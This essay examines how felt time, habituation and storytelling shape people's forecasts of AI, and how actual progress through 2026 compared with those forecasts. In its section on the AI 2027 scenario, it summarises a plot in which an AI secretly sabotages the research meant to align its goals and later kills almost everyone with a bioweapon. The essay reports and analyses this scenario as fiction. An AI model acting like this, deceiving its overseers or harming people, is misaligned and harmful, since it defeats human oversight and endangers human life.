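Gal Zauberman and colleagues, in *Discounting Time and Time Discounting* (2009), asked people to mark on a line how long future periods of various lengths felt. Longer periods felt longer, but by much less than the actual difference in length.

Suppose that felt distance grows with the square root of the number of years. If a forecaster moves her median date for an event from 16 years away to 4, she cuts the wait by three-quarters, but the event feels only half as distant. An early date would therefore feel more remote, relative to a late one, than it really is. The square root is only an assumption, and forecasts of AI often cover much longer periods than the ones people judge in such experiments.

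Zauberman and colleagues also asked how much extra people wanted for waiting for a reward. People typically want more extra per month for a short delay than for a long one, as if they became more patient with time. When the researchers calculated the extra amount per unit of felt time instead of calendar time, it stayed roughly constant. This suggests that felt distance influences decisions even when people know the date.

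In *1995 Feels So Close Yet So Far* (2010), Zauberman and other colleagues reported three studies in which a past event felt longer ago when people could easily think of later events connected with it. Unconnected events made no difference. The effect did not depend on the date people gave for the event, so these studies separate the feeling from the date more clearly than the construal-level studies do.

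By analogy, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 should feel longer ago to someone who has followed every model since than to someone who has ignored them. Progress since then may seem slower to the first person because it seems to have taken more time. Following a field closely would then make change look gradual in a second way, besides the effect Wagenaar and Timmers found when they showed people more figures from a growing series.

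The unit of time can also change what people do about an event. In *When Does the Future Begin?* (2015), Neil Lewis and Daphna Oyserman found that people planned to start saving four times sooner for a retirement 10,950 days away than for one 30 years away, although the two periods are the same length. They found no change in how close retirement felt, but people who thought in days felt more connected to their future selves. So telling someone that superintelligence is 1,500 days away might make her prepare sooner without making it feel any nearer.

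*The Temporal Doppler Effect* (Caruso and colleagues, 2013) reports that future events feel closer than equally distant past ones, which goes against the idea that the future generally feels remote. Valentine's Day felt closer to people asked a week before it than to people asked a week after. People also rated a point one year in the future as closer than a point one year in the past. Caruso and colleagues suggest that this is because people feel themselves moving towards the future, much as they move through space. In one experiment, the difference disappeared when participants moved backwards through a virtual scene.

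If the same is true of AI, an event expected four years from now should feel closer than one that happened four years ago. This effect and the compression of long periods don't together clearly predict how remote the singularity should feel. To find out, someone would have to ask people both to give a date and to rate how distant the event feels, then see how the two answers are related.

### When achievements stop seeming remarkable

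People may also fail to feel the singularity approaching because they get used to each step. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter credits the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the remark that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Hofstadter also speculated there that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1996 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hofstadter told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't.

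Deep Blue showed that Hofstadter was wrong to believe that only a general mind could play chess that well. It was reasonable for him to learn this, though it may also look like moving the goalposts. Habituation, by contrast, means that people respond less to something because they have met it repeatedly, even if they have learned nothing new about what it shows. Learning and habituation are hard to tell apart from the outside. LeCun's reply to Musk about cars and teenage drivers, for instance, was neither, since he had been using that example for years before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

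Whatever the reason, a threshold that keeps rising can make steady progress feel like standing still. Suppose ability doubles every d years, and a person will count the singularity as having arrived only when machines are m times as able as they are today, whatever day that is. The time left is always

d · log2(m).

Suppose a reader defines the singularity as the point when AI is 1,000 times as capable as it is today, and she updates "today" each time she makes a forecast. If ability doubles every year, the singularity will always be about ten years away, even though she understands exponential growth correctly. If she had kept the threshold she set at the start, AI would have reached it in about ten years. A fixed measure such as METR's time horizon is therefore useful even to people who doubt that it measures intelligence.

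How fast change seems also depends on what people compare it with. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky remarked that humanity has advanced explosively by the standards of other living things, but that this doesn't seem ridiculously fast to humans. Altman expected AI progress to feel similar, with wonders becoming routine as they arrive. If they are right, people living through an intelligence explosion might find it fairly normal for as long as they could keep up with it.

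These are observations about how people talk, and most come from people with a view about AI to defend. To measure habituation, researchers would have to ask the same people, before and after an achievement, what they would count as machine intelligence and how close it felt. They would also have to check that those people had heard about the achievement, since some of Meikle's participants may not have known that a computer had already won at poker.

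Meikle came closest to testing the gap between people's forecasts about AI and their feelings about it. He found that people agreed only weakly with what their own estimates of progress implied, but he did not ask how far away those implications felt.

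## How does the way a story is told change the date a reader expects?

People find it hard to picture the singularity, but a writer can supply the missing details, such as a company, a worried president and the month when everything changes. Psychologists have found that details like these affect how likely an event seems. Most of their experiments measured probabilities rather than dates, but changing the probability a reader gives an event can also change when she expects it. Suppose a reader thinks the singularity has the same chance of arriving in every year until it comes, and a 10% chance of arriving within five years. Her median date is then about 33 years away. If a story raises her five-year estimate to 20%, her median date is less than 16 years away.

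### Imagining an outcome

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Students who imagined a Carter victory thought he was more likely to win than students who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would play in a major end-of-season game, but what students imagined had no visible effect on the season record they predicted. The effect may therefore be weaker when people have to name a number, such as a date.

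Asking students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it made no difference. Carroll concluded that people were judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind, which is called the availability heuristic.

In *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance*, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) showed that imagining can also change what people do. They told some homeowners about the benefits of cable television, which was new at the time, and asked others to imagine enjoying those benefits. About 47% of those who imagined the benefits later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who were only told about them.

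Trying to imagine an event can also make it seem less likely, if the event is hard to imagine. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, first published in 1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues told students about an invented disease. Some read of familiar symptoms such as headaches, and others of vague ones such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the familiar symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch the disease, while struggling to imagine the vague ones made them think it less likely.

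By analogy, someone who tries and fails to picture the singularity may decide that it won't happen soon. A vivid scenario could change her mind without giving her any new evidence. But these were small experiments about elections, television and illness, and people already understood the events involved.

### Why a detailed story is less likely to come true

Each detail in a story is another thing that has to happen, so it can only lower the chance that the whole story comes true. People often judge the more detailed story to be more likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. About 85% of students thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller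 is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

They found it among professional forecasters too. At a conference in 1982, they asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The first group's average answer was 0.14% and the second's was 0.47%. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations, so they judged the two events together more than three times as likely as the break alone, even though the combination is less likely.

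The effect depends partly on wording. When Klaus Fiedler asked in 1988 how many of a hundred women like Linda would fit each description, the share of people who made the mistake fell from 91% to 22%. This remedy is harder to apply to the singularity, because there is only one future and a hundred possible ones are hard to picture.

If a scenario has eight steps, each 80% likely given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all eight happen is 0.8^8, or about 17%. The whole story will probably not come true, even though each step seems likely.

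However, a scenario's outcome can happen even if some of its steps fail. If one company fails to automate its research, another may succeed by a different method. The last column of the table assumes that each failed step has a 50% chance of being replaced by something else that does the same job.

| Chance of each step | Chance that all eight happen as told | Chance of the same end, allowing substitutes |
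|---|---|---|
| 95% | 66% | 82% |
| 90% | 43% | 66% |
| 80% | 17% | 43% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 10% |

So 17% is the chance of this particular story, but its ending may be much more likely. Multiplying probabilities can also mislead in the other direction, because a critic can make almost anything look impossible by splitting it into more and more steps and giving each one a modest chance.

Substitutes usually take time, which delays the date. Suppose each of the eight steps has an 80% chance of taking three months and otherwise takes a year. A writer who chooses the most likely outcome at every step will tell a story that lasts 24 months. On average, the eight steps will take about 38 months, and there is an 83% chance that they will take more than 24. A story can therefore lead readers to expect too early a date even when each of its steps is plausible.

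### Lists and plans

Listing the ways an event could happen also tends to make it seem more likely. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler reported asking Stanford students about causes of death in the United States. Some estimated the chance that a person had died of natural causes, and their answers averaged 58%. Others gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes, and these added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53% when students saw accidents and murder listed separately.

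The effect depends on what the list contains. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that listing typical examples made little difference, while listing unusual ones could lower the estimate. A writer who names several plausible routes to superintelligence may make it seem nearer, but naming far-fetched routes may have the opposite effect. If a sceptic splits "delays" into chip shortages, regulation, lawsuits and war, a reader may well expect a later date than if the sceptic had used the single word.

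The experiments closest to forecasting a date ask people to predict when they will finish their own work. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their final-year theses (*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, 1994). On average, the students expected to need 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it could. They actually took 56 days on average, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted.

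In another of these studies, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a task. They talked mostly about their plans and very little about how long similar work had taken them before. The bias toward early dates disappeared when Buehler and colleagues had people connect their past experience to the new task. People who predicted when somebody else would finish named dates that were too late. If AI research is similar, people at AI companies would expect their own breakthroughs too early, and outsiders would expect them too late.

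Thinking about detail can also make the expected date later. In *If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate*, Justin Kruger and Matt Evans (2004) found that people gave longer estimates for a task when they first listed its parts. This may be because listing the parts reminds people of work they had forgotten, whereas a plan describes how the work goes when nothing interrupts it. A scenario can contain either kind of detail, but most stories about fast progress contain more detail about uninterrupted work than about easily forgotten steps.

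### Absorption in a story

Melanie Green and Timothy Brock studied how absorption in a story, which they called transportation, affects readers (*The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, 2000). In one of their stories, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre. In the first experiment, with 97 people, readers who were more absorbed held beliefs closer to those the story implied. In another, readers who were more absorbed noticed fewer false notes in the text. Labelling the story as fact or fiction generally made no difference.

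Most of these results are correlations, and people who already share a story's outlook may find it easier to become absorbed in it. Green and Brock addressed this in an experiment with 258 people by giving some readers instructions that made it harder to become absorbed. Those readers agreed with the story less. But none of the stories contained a forecast, so the experiments can't show whether absorbed readers accept a date as readily as a view of the world.

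### Four ways of telling the same history

Writers on the singularity mostly arrange their material in one of four ways, and each suggests a different date.

Kurzweil tells the history of the universe as six epochs. In the first four, information exists in atoms, then in DNA, then in brains, then in technology. In the fifth, technology merges with human intelligence, and in the sixth, intelligence spreads through the universe. He places people alive today near the end of the fourth, just before the climax of a story billions of years long, much as his chart of shrinking gaps between milestones does. This makes the singularity seem due, although the number of epochs depends on how he divided history.

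A countdown starts from the present and moves forward month by month. Readers can check each month's events against the news, so a countdown is the easiest of the four to prove wrong.

Others tell the history of AI as a series of disappointments. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus recalls that people promised in 2012 that everyone would have driverless cars by 2017, and in 2023 that AI would stop making things up within months. A reader of this history learns to add years to any promise, but not how many. The history also makes a late success look like a failure. Driverless cars, for example, were running in about ten cities when Marcus wrote in 2025, by his account.

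The fourth arrangement follows a technology from its invention into ordinary use, as Narayanan and Kapoor do with electricity. Since factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, the reader expects AI to take decades too. But the story begins once the technology exists, so it gives the reader little basis for predicting when the next invention will come.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 would fit into several kinds of story. Kurzweil could present it as a sign that the fifth epoch is beginning, and the writer of a countdown could count it as a milestone. In a history of false dawns, it would join chess as another feat that people once thought would require a mind like ours. In a history of adoption, it would be an invention that few businesses had yet learned to use. Where the writer begins and what she counts affect the date a reader expects, even before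 she gives any evidence about the future.

A writer can also avoid suggesting one date by telling several stories. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* sets out five scenarios so that policy-makers can test their plans against all of them. They range from a new AI winter (a period when interest and funding collapse) to an intelligence explosion.

### Acceleration in fiction

Novelists have to show change speeding up in a book that people read at a steady pace. Charles Stross built *Accelerando* (2005) from nine stories, set roughly a decade apart, about three generations of one family. The hero of the first story lives off his ideas and is always online in a recognisable early twenty-first century. By the later stories, the machine descendants of human technology have taken apart the inner planets to make computers. Each story covers about as many years as the last but much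 more change. If the amount of change doubled with each story, the ninth would contain 256 times as much as the first, and more than the other eight together.

In Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), people travel into the future inside sealed bubbles where time stands still. Those who come out millions of years later find that everyone else vanished in the twenty-third century, and they never learn for certain why. Vinge doesn't show the singularity, but he conveys the acceleration of technology by giving far more powerful machines to travellers who entered their bubbles only a few years later than others. The gap is smaller in *Rainbows End* (2006), set around 2025, where a poet recovers from Alzheimer's disease and has to go back to school because the world changed so much while he was ill.

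All three books skip stretches of time, so readers see large jumps instead of small steps. This may make them expect faster change, just as Wagenaar and Timmers' students named larger numbers when they saw fewer figures. Nobody has tested this with novels.

Dates in fiction aren't necessarily forecasts. Vinge's 1986 story put the disappearance about two centuries ahead, but in 1993 he expected the singularity by 2030.

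### A month-by-month countdown

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known recent countdown, appeared on 3 April 2025. It tells how a fictional American company called OpenBrain develops superintelligence by the end of 2027. Five sections cover the period from mid-2025 to the end of 2026, and then the story goes month by month. Because the sections cover less and less time, events seem to speed up, an effect Stross creates by putting more change into each decade.

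In *50*, an episode of his podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) asked Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, to describe the plot. By early 2026, with AI's help, AI software is improving 1.5 times as fast as people could improve it alone. In early 2027, OpenBrain's systems come close to automating all coding, and China steals the best one. The systems then improve themselves, going from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. Staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep its goals in line with human ones, and someone leaks the evidence to The New York Times. A committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to slow down.

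At this point the story splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, changes its methods and is lucky enough to succeed. The intelligence explosion happens in 2027 in both endings, so choosing between them gives readers no real alternative to that date.

Lifland told Filan that nobody had written a scenario that followed AI all the way to superintelligence in a way his team found plausible. He thought a concrete story would give people something to disagree with, help those who agreed with it set priorities, and reach a wide audience, partly because a scenario "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. That effect is close to what one would expect from the experiments on imagination. His team also wanted readers to be able to judge years later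 who had been right.

They also learned from writing in detail. When they tried to write a happy ending in which making AI safe took much longer than a few months, they couldn't come up with political events that seemed realistic. They included a hopeful ending partly because they feared a single ending would make them look too sure of themselves.

In the printed version of its scenario *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project says it wrote by repeatedly asking what would happen next. When the team reached an ending, they threw the draft away and started again. They also used about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

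Lifland was aware of the flaw in this method. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. A writer who always picks the likelier outcome will leave it out of every month, even though there is a 63% chance that it happens at least once in the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027. Lifland thought the team should probably have included more such events, though critics would then have called each one far-fetched. He put the chance that an AI would adopt the specific goals it has in the story at perhaps 10 or 20%.

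### The date in the title and the authors' own dates

The year in the title was the forecasters' most likely year, or mode, and their medians were later. When Kokotajlo and Lifland began the first draft in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median was 2027, but it had moved to 2028 by the time they published. Changing the dates in a story is harder than updating numbers in a spreadsheet. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander admits that they kept 2027 partly "because it would be annoying to change", and suggests reading the story as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile. Lifland likewise told Filan that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

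The table, based on AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, gives the two men's median forecasts for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024, first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
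| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | 2035 |

In January 2026 newspapers reported that the authors had delayed their forecast of AI destroying humanity. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted the old date for AI that codes by itself, 2027, with a new one in the early 2030s, and gave 2034 for superintelligence. The group objected that such articles compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the output of a new model that used Lifland's median assumptions, and attributed the result to Kokotajlo. His own median for expert-level AI had moved by two to three years since publication, and the most likely year had moved even less, to 2028 or 2029. Much of the apparent delay therefore came from comparing two different statistics, and the year in the forecast's title made that mistake easier.

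The dates soon moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much that he thought a time horizon of one year, rather than three, could be enough to automate coding. FutureSearch, which had contributed more cautious forecasts to the original project, describes in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) how the AI 2027 team drifted towards FutureSearch's position during 2025 and then "snapped back".

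METR's report on Anthropic led forecasters to change their dates again. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given such an AI only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

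### Did the story change readers' dates?

Nobody seems to have published a study that asked people for a date before and after they read *AI 2027* or a similar scenario. A good study would randomly assign people to read either the story or a plain summary of the same argument, and ask both groups for a median date. Without the summary group, researchers couldn't separate the effect of the storytelling from that of the evidence.

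The only evidence available is impressions. Lifland told Filan that the scenario had attracted more attention than he expected, and that many readers had come to think AI "could happen quickly". He also thought the title had led some people to focus on 2027 itself, and that others were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the authors' median forecast. But people who decide to read a long scenario about superintelligence may be unusually open to the idea, and those who write to the scenario's authors may be even more so.

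While Lifland worked on the scenario, his median moved seven years earlier, from 2038 to 2031. He attributes this to better test results than he had expected, early versions of the group's forecasting model, and partly to spending a lot of time with people who expected AI sooner. Imagining the story for over a year may also have had an effect, but Kokotajlo's median moved later by a year over the same period, so writing a fast scenario doesn't always move a forecaster's date earlier.

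### Criticism of the form and of the model

Marcus praised *AI 2027* as fiction and rejected it as science. He argued that it persuades through the techniques of a thriller, and cited the Linda problem as an example of how badly people estimate probabilities from vivid stories. In his view, each AI system in the plot, from Agent-1 to Agent-5, is more impressive than the last, but *AI 2027* never explains how anyone builds them. He noticed that the story often turns to a worried president just where a reader might want to know how the technology works.

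Marcus also supposed that the darker ending needs eight independent things to happen, gave each a generous 5% chance, and multiplied to get about 1 in 26 billion. The result depends heavily on the inputs. If each step had an 80% chance given the ones before, the answer would be 17%. Even at 5% per step, an even chance of a substitute whenever a step fails would raise the result to about 1 in 170. But Marcus was calculating the chance of a very specific ending, in which the AI keeps bioengineered, human-like creatures as pets, and few substitutes would lead to exactly that. His estimate is much less informative about when superintelligence might arrive.

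He expected AI agents of the first type to remain demonstrations that still needed debugging "for years". By September 2025, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had annualized revenue of more than $500 million. But he was right to doubt that agents would be great at AI research by the end of 2025. The authors later conceded that agents were helping a lot with coding and much less with the rest of the research.

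Another line of criticism concerned the forecasting model that the authors published alongside the story. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, examines its roughly 300 lines of code. The main target, as *The practical value of flawed models* explains, was a growth curve steeper than an exponential, for which titotal found no good justification. On this curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes about 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months, all the later ones together take only 9d more, because

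d + 0.9d + 0.81d + … = 10d.

With a first doubling of five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its starting length. The curve therefore has a date built into it, much like the hyperbola that von Foerster fitted to world population. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms, but not that flaws in a model make this kind of forecasting worthless. He corrected the model, and by July 2025 his median was two years later than at publication.

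### How the scenario has fared

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares the AI 2027 story with what happened. It gives each measurable prediction a pace, where 100% means that events moved exactly as fast as in the story. By February 2026 the overall pace was about 65%. The best score on a test of fixing software was 74.5% in mid-2025, instead of the predicted 85%. OpenAI reached a value of 500 billion dollars in October 2025 instead of June, but it earned slightly more than predicted. Rival companies were also closer together than in the story, within two months of each other instead of three to nine.

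These scores depend on how one calculates them. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75%. METR's time horizon for 80% success was growing at 104% of the pace of a typical fast run of the group's model, but at only 66% of the pace on the group's original chart, which contained an error. The speed-up that AI gives to AI research scored 17%. One of the graders explained on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team had since lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the story.

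By August, events were moving roughly 70 to 90% as fast as the story, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). If that pace stayed the same, dividing the time the story allows for an event by the pace would give the time the event would actually take, and so its date.

| Pace compared with the story | Fully automated coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | start of 2027 | end of 2027 |
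| 90% | March 2027 | spring 2028 |
| 70% | autumn 2027 | early 2029 |
| 65% | end of 2027 | mid-2029 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, superintelligence comes only about a year and a half later than in the story. In February the group added about another year because it expected companies to increase their computing power and staff more slowly. Kokotajlo uses this kind of comparison with the scenario to adjust his own forecasts, and in August it led him to move his date for automated coding one month earlier.

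The authors chose the measures and graded themselves, but there is some outside evidence. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the past 18 months. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning 38 billion dollars a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around 65 billion. The story was less accurate about politics and public opinion. In the plot, the Chinese government merges its AI companies into one national project, but this had apparently not happened by August. The survey that the authors had chosen also showed no rise in public concern about AI.

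Whether events are still behind the story now depends on the measure. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the story on that measure. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this below 4%. But Naam's figures from inside OpenAI are falling further behind the story.

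Zvi Mowshowitz thought the group was right to move its dates earlier, but he worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of one possibility. He advised against any plan that would fail if the crucial events took longer.

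## Have forecasts of AI in fact been too slow?

If people expect too little change because they think in straight lines, most forecasts of AI should have been too slow. Over the 18 months to October 2026, most of them were. Todd scored several groups and found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow. Only the heads of AI companies expected too much, and they were not far off. Advances they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

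Todd also scored his own numbers for 2026, and they turned out too low. In March 2025 he had argued that AI as capable as people might well arrive by 2030, and many readers had accused him of repeating AI companies' hype.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Much of the evidence comes from LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute set up to replace bold claims with checkable forecasts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe surveying 339 experts every month. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer. Todd joined in August 2025.

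The table combines Todd's figures with figures from two of the panel's reports, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of hard programming problems.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
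|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, end of 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
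| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The programming forecast looks like the worst miss, because the experts had not expected a score of 33% until the end of 2030 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has already reached it. But the test had only 15 problems, as a reader of the panel's report pointed out, so GPT-5.2 needed to solve only five. Earlier models had already solved three between them.

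These misses also aren't independent. If AI happens to improve unusually fast for 18 months, nearly every forecast of what it can do will be too low, so the table is closer to one observation than to five.

In an older tournament, held in 2022, the same institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists for predictions about AI, climate, weapons and disease. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025. Across this and three other tests of AI, superforecasters gave an average chance of 9.7% to what happened, and specialists gave 24.6%.

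AI researchers have also kept moving their dates earlier. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* has the subtitle "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". In 2016, researchers expected machines to be better than people at every task in 45 years; by 2024, they expected it in 18, as Portfolio points out. Forecasters who used what they knew without bias should revise their dates in both directions, but all three revisions since 2016 have brought the date closer. Three is a small number of revisions, though, and nobody can check the accuracy of the dates themselves until such machines exist.

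Readers of the website AI Digest did much better. At the end of 2024, 421 of them forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were also nearly right for a set of open-ended research problems, too low for computer use and cybersecurity, and too high for a test of fixing software, where they predicted 88% and the best system scored 80.9%.

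These people were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their results do not show that people who expect the singularity soon are better forecasters. Within the group, those with later dates did slightly better, though the difference could be chance. In the 2022 tournament, too, people's accuracy so far was almost unrelated to how much risk they saw in the long run. A good score for 2025 is therefore weak evidence that someone's date for the singularity is right.

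### Thirty years or less than two

The largest error concerned mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on a par with the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Mathematicians had solved only one of these seven problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. AI solved another, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, also a Millennium Prize problem.

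The researchers expected to wait about 30 years but waited less than two, so their estimate was at least fifteen times too long. In the experiments on prices, interest and disease, people judged as if growth took 1.6 to 3.6 times as long as it really does. Even if the researchers had that bias in full, it would explain only a small part of their error.

The LEAP panel was less certain. Its median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance by 2040, and another quarter gave at most 30%. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the result. He did so in July 2025, and Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

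Bettors and hobbyists did no better when they had to name a date. On the forecasting site Metaculus, users predict when an AI working independently will settle a Millennium problem and a journal will publish the proof (Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024)). In January 2025, their median forecast was December 2033. By June 2026, three months before the first solution, it had slipped to December 2035. However, only 14 people had answered by the first date and 17 by the second, and the forecasts include the time to publication, which can take years.

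People sounded more confident in AI when answering a different question. In December 2024, 225 Metaculus users gave a 40% chance on *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* The question is about who will solve the next problem, not when, so someone who expected no solution from anyone before 2060 could have answered 40% or more.

Todd says his own forecast missed partly because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having a new idea. Someone who believes in such a gap will forecast a late date even if she extends the curve of test scores perfectly.

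### Did straight-line thinking cause the errors?

Todd blames two mistakes for most of his other low forecasts. One was that he often chose a number halfway between the older rate of progress and the faster rate that had begun in 2024, because in early 2025 it was unclear which would continue. The faster rate continued, so those forecasts were too low. A person can make this mistake while choosing between two exponentials, so it doesn't depend on thinking in straight lines.

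His other mistake is more like exponential growth bias. He hadn't fully appreciated that a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. He had been treating it as equal to a rise from 10% to 12%, as someone who thinks in straight lines would.

A score can't keep doubling, because it stops at 100%. A better rule multiplies the odds of success. At 2%, a system solves one problem for every 49 it fails, and at 4% it solves one for every 24, so its odds have roughly doubled. Going from 10% to 20% slightly more than doubles them, while going from 10% to 12% raises them by less than a quarter.

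FrontierMath shows how much this matters. The best score rose from 2% at the end of 2024 (24% counting o3, which OpenAI had just announced) to 40.7% at the end of 2025. The table repeats the 2025 change for one more year, either by adding the same number of points or multiplying the odds by the same factor.

| Score taken for the end of 2024 | End of 2026, adding points | End of 2026, multiplying odds |
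|---|---|---|
| 24% (with o3) | 57% | 60% |
| 2% (without o3) | 79% | 96% |

The choice of starting point matters more here than the choice of curve. Starting from o3, someone who got the growth right would still have predicted only 60%. Todd couldn't have done this calculation in August 2025, because he didn't know the end-of-year score. But his 32% was only eight points above o3's score, less than half the rise that took place in 2025. He also predicted 97% for 2030, so he expected the pace to pick up.

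The LEAP panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon allow a closer test. In April and May 2026, the panel predicted the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of the year. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling about every 216 days. This is close to METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, so the median expert was not ignoring exponential growth. The more recent doubling time of 131 days would have given 5.8 hours. Todd, who had corrected his mistake by then, predicted six hours.

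The answers about eight hours are stranger. The table compares the date each group gave with the dates obtained by extending its median forecast for the end of 2026 in two ways.

| Group | Horizon expected at the end of 2026 | Eight hours if it keeps doubling at that pace | Eight hours on a straight line | Group's median date for eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | September 2027 | September 2028 | 2030 |
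| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | September 2027 | July 2028 | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | December 2027 | April 2029 | 2037 |

The superforecasters' date lies on a straight line. The experts gave a later date, and the public a much later one. Both groups seem to have expected progress to slow, as Ge and colleagues did when they fitted their S-curve, or to have allowed for long delays. The medians for different questions may also come from different people, so the comparison describes the groups, not individual forecasters. Even so, Kurzweil's explanation predicts dates on the straight line, and two of the three groups gave later ones.

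Revenue forecasts were also too low, even though people assumed exponential growth. The AI Digest's forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of 16 billion dollars by the end of 2025, but it reached 30.4 billion. Epoch AI looked at the forecasters' reasoning and found that many had assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, when it grew almost fivefold. Some had also started from an outdated figure, but tripling the correct one would have given only 19.2 billion, so most of the error came from underestimating growth.

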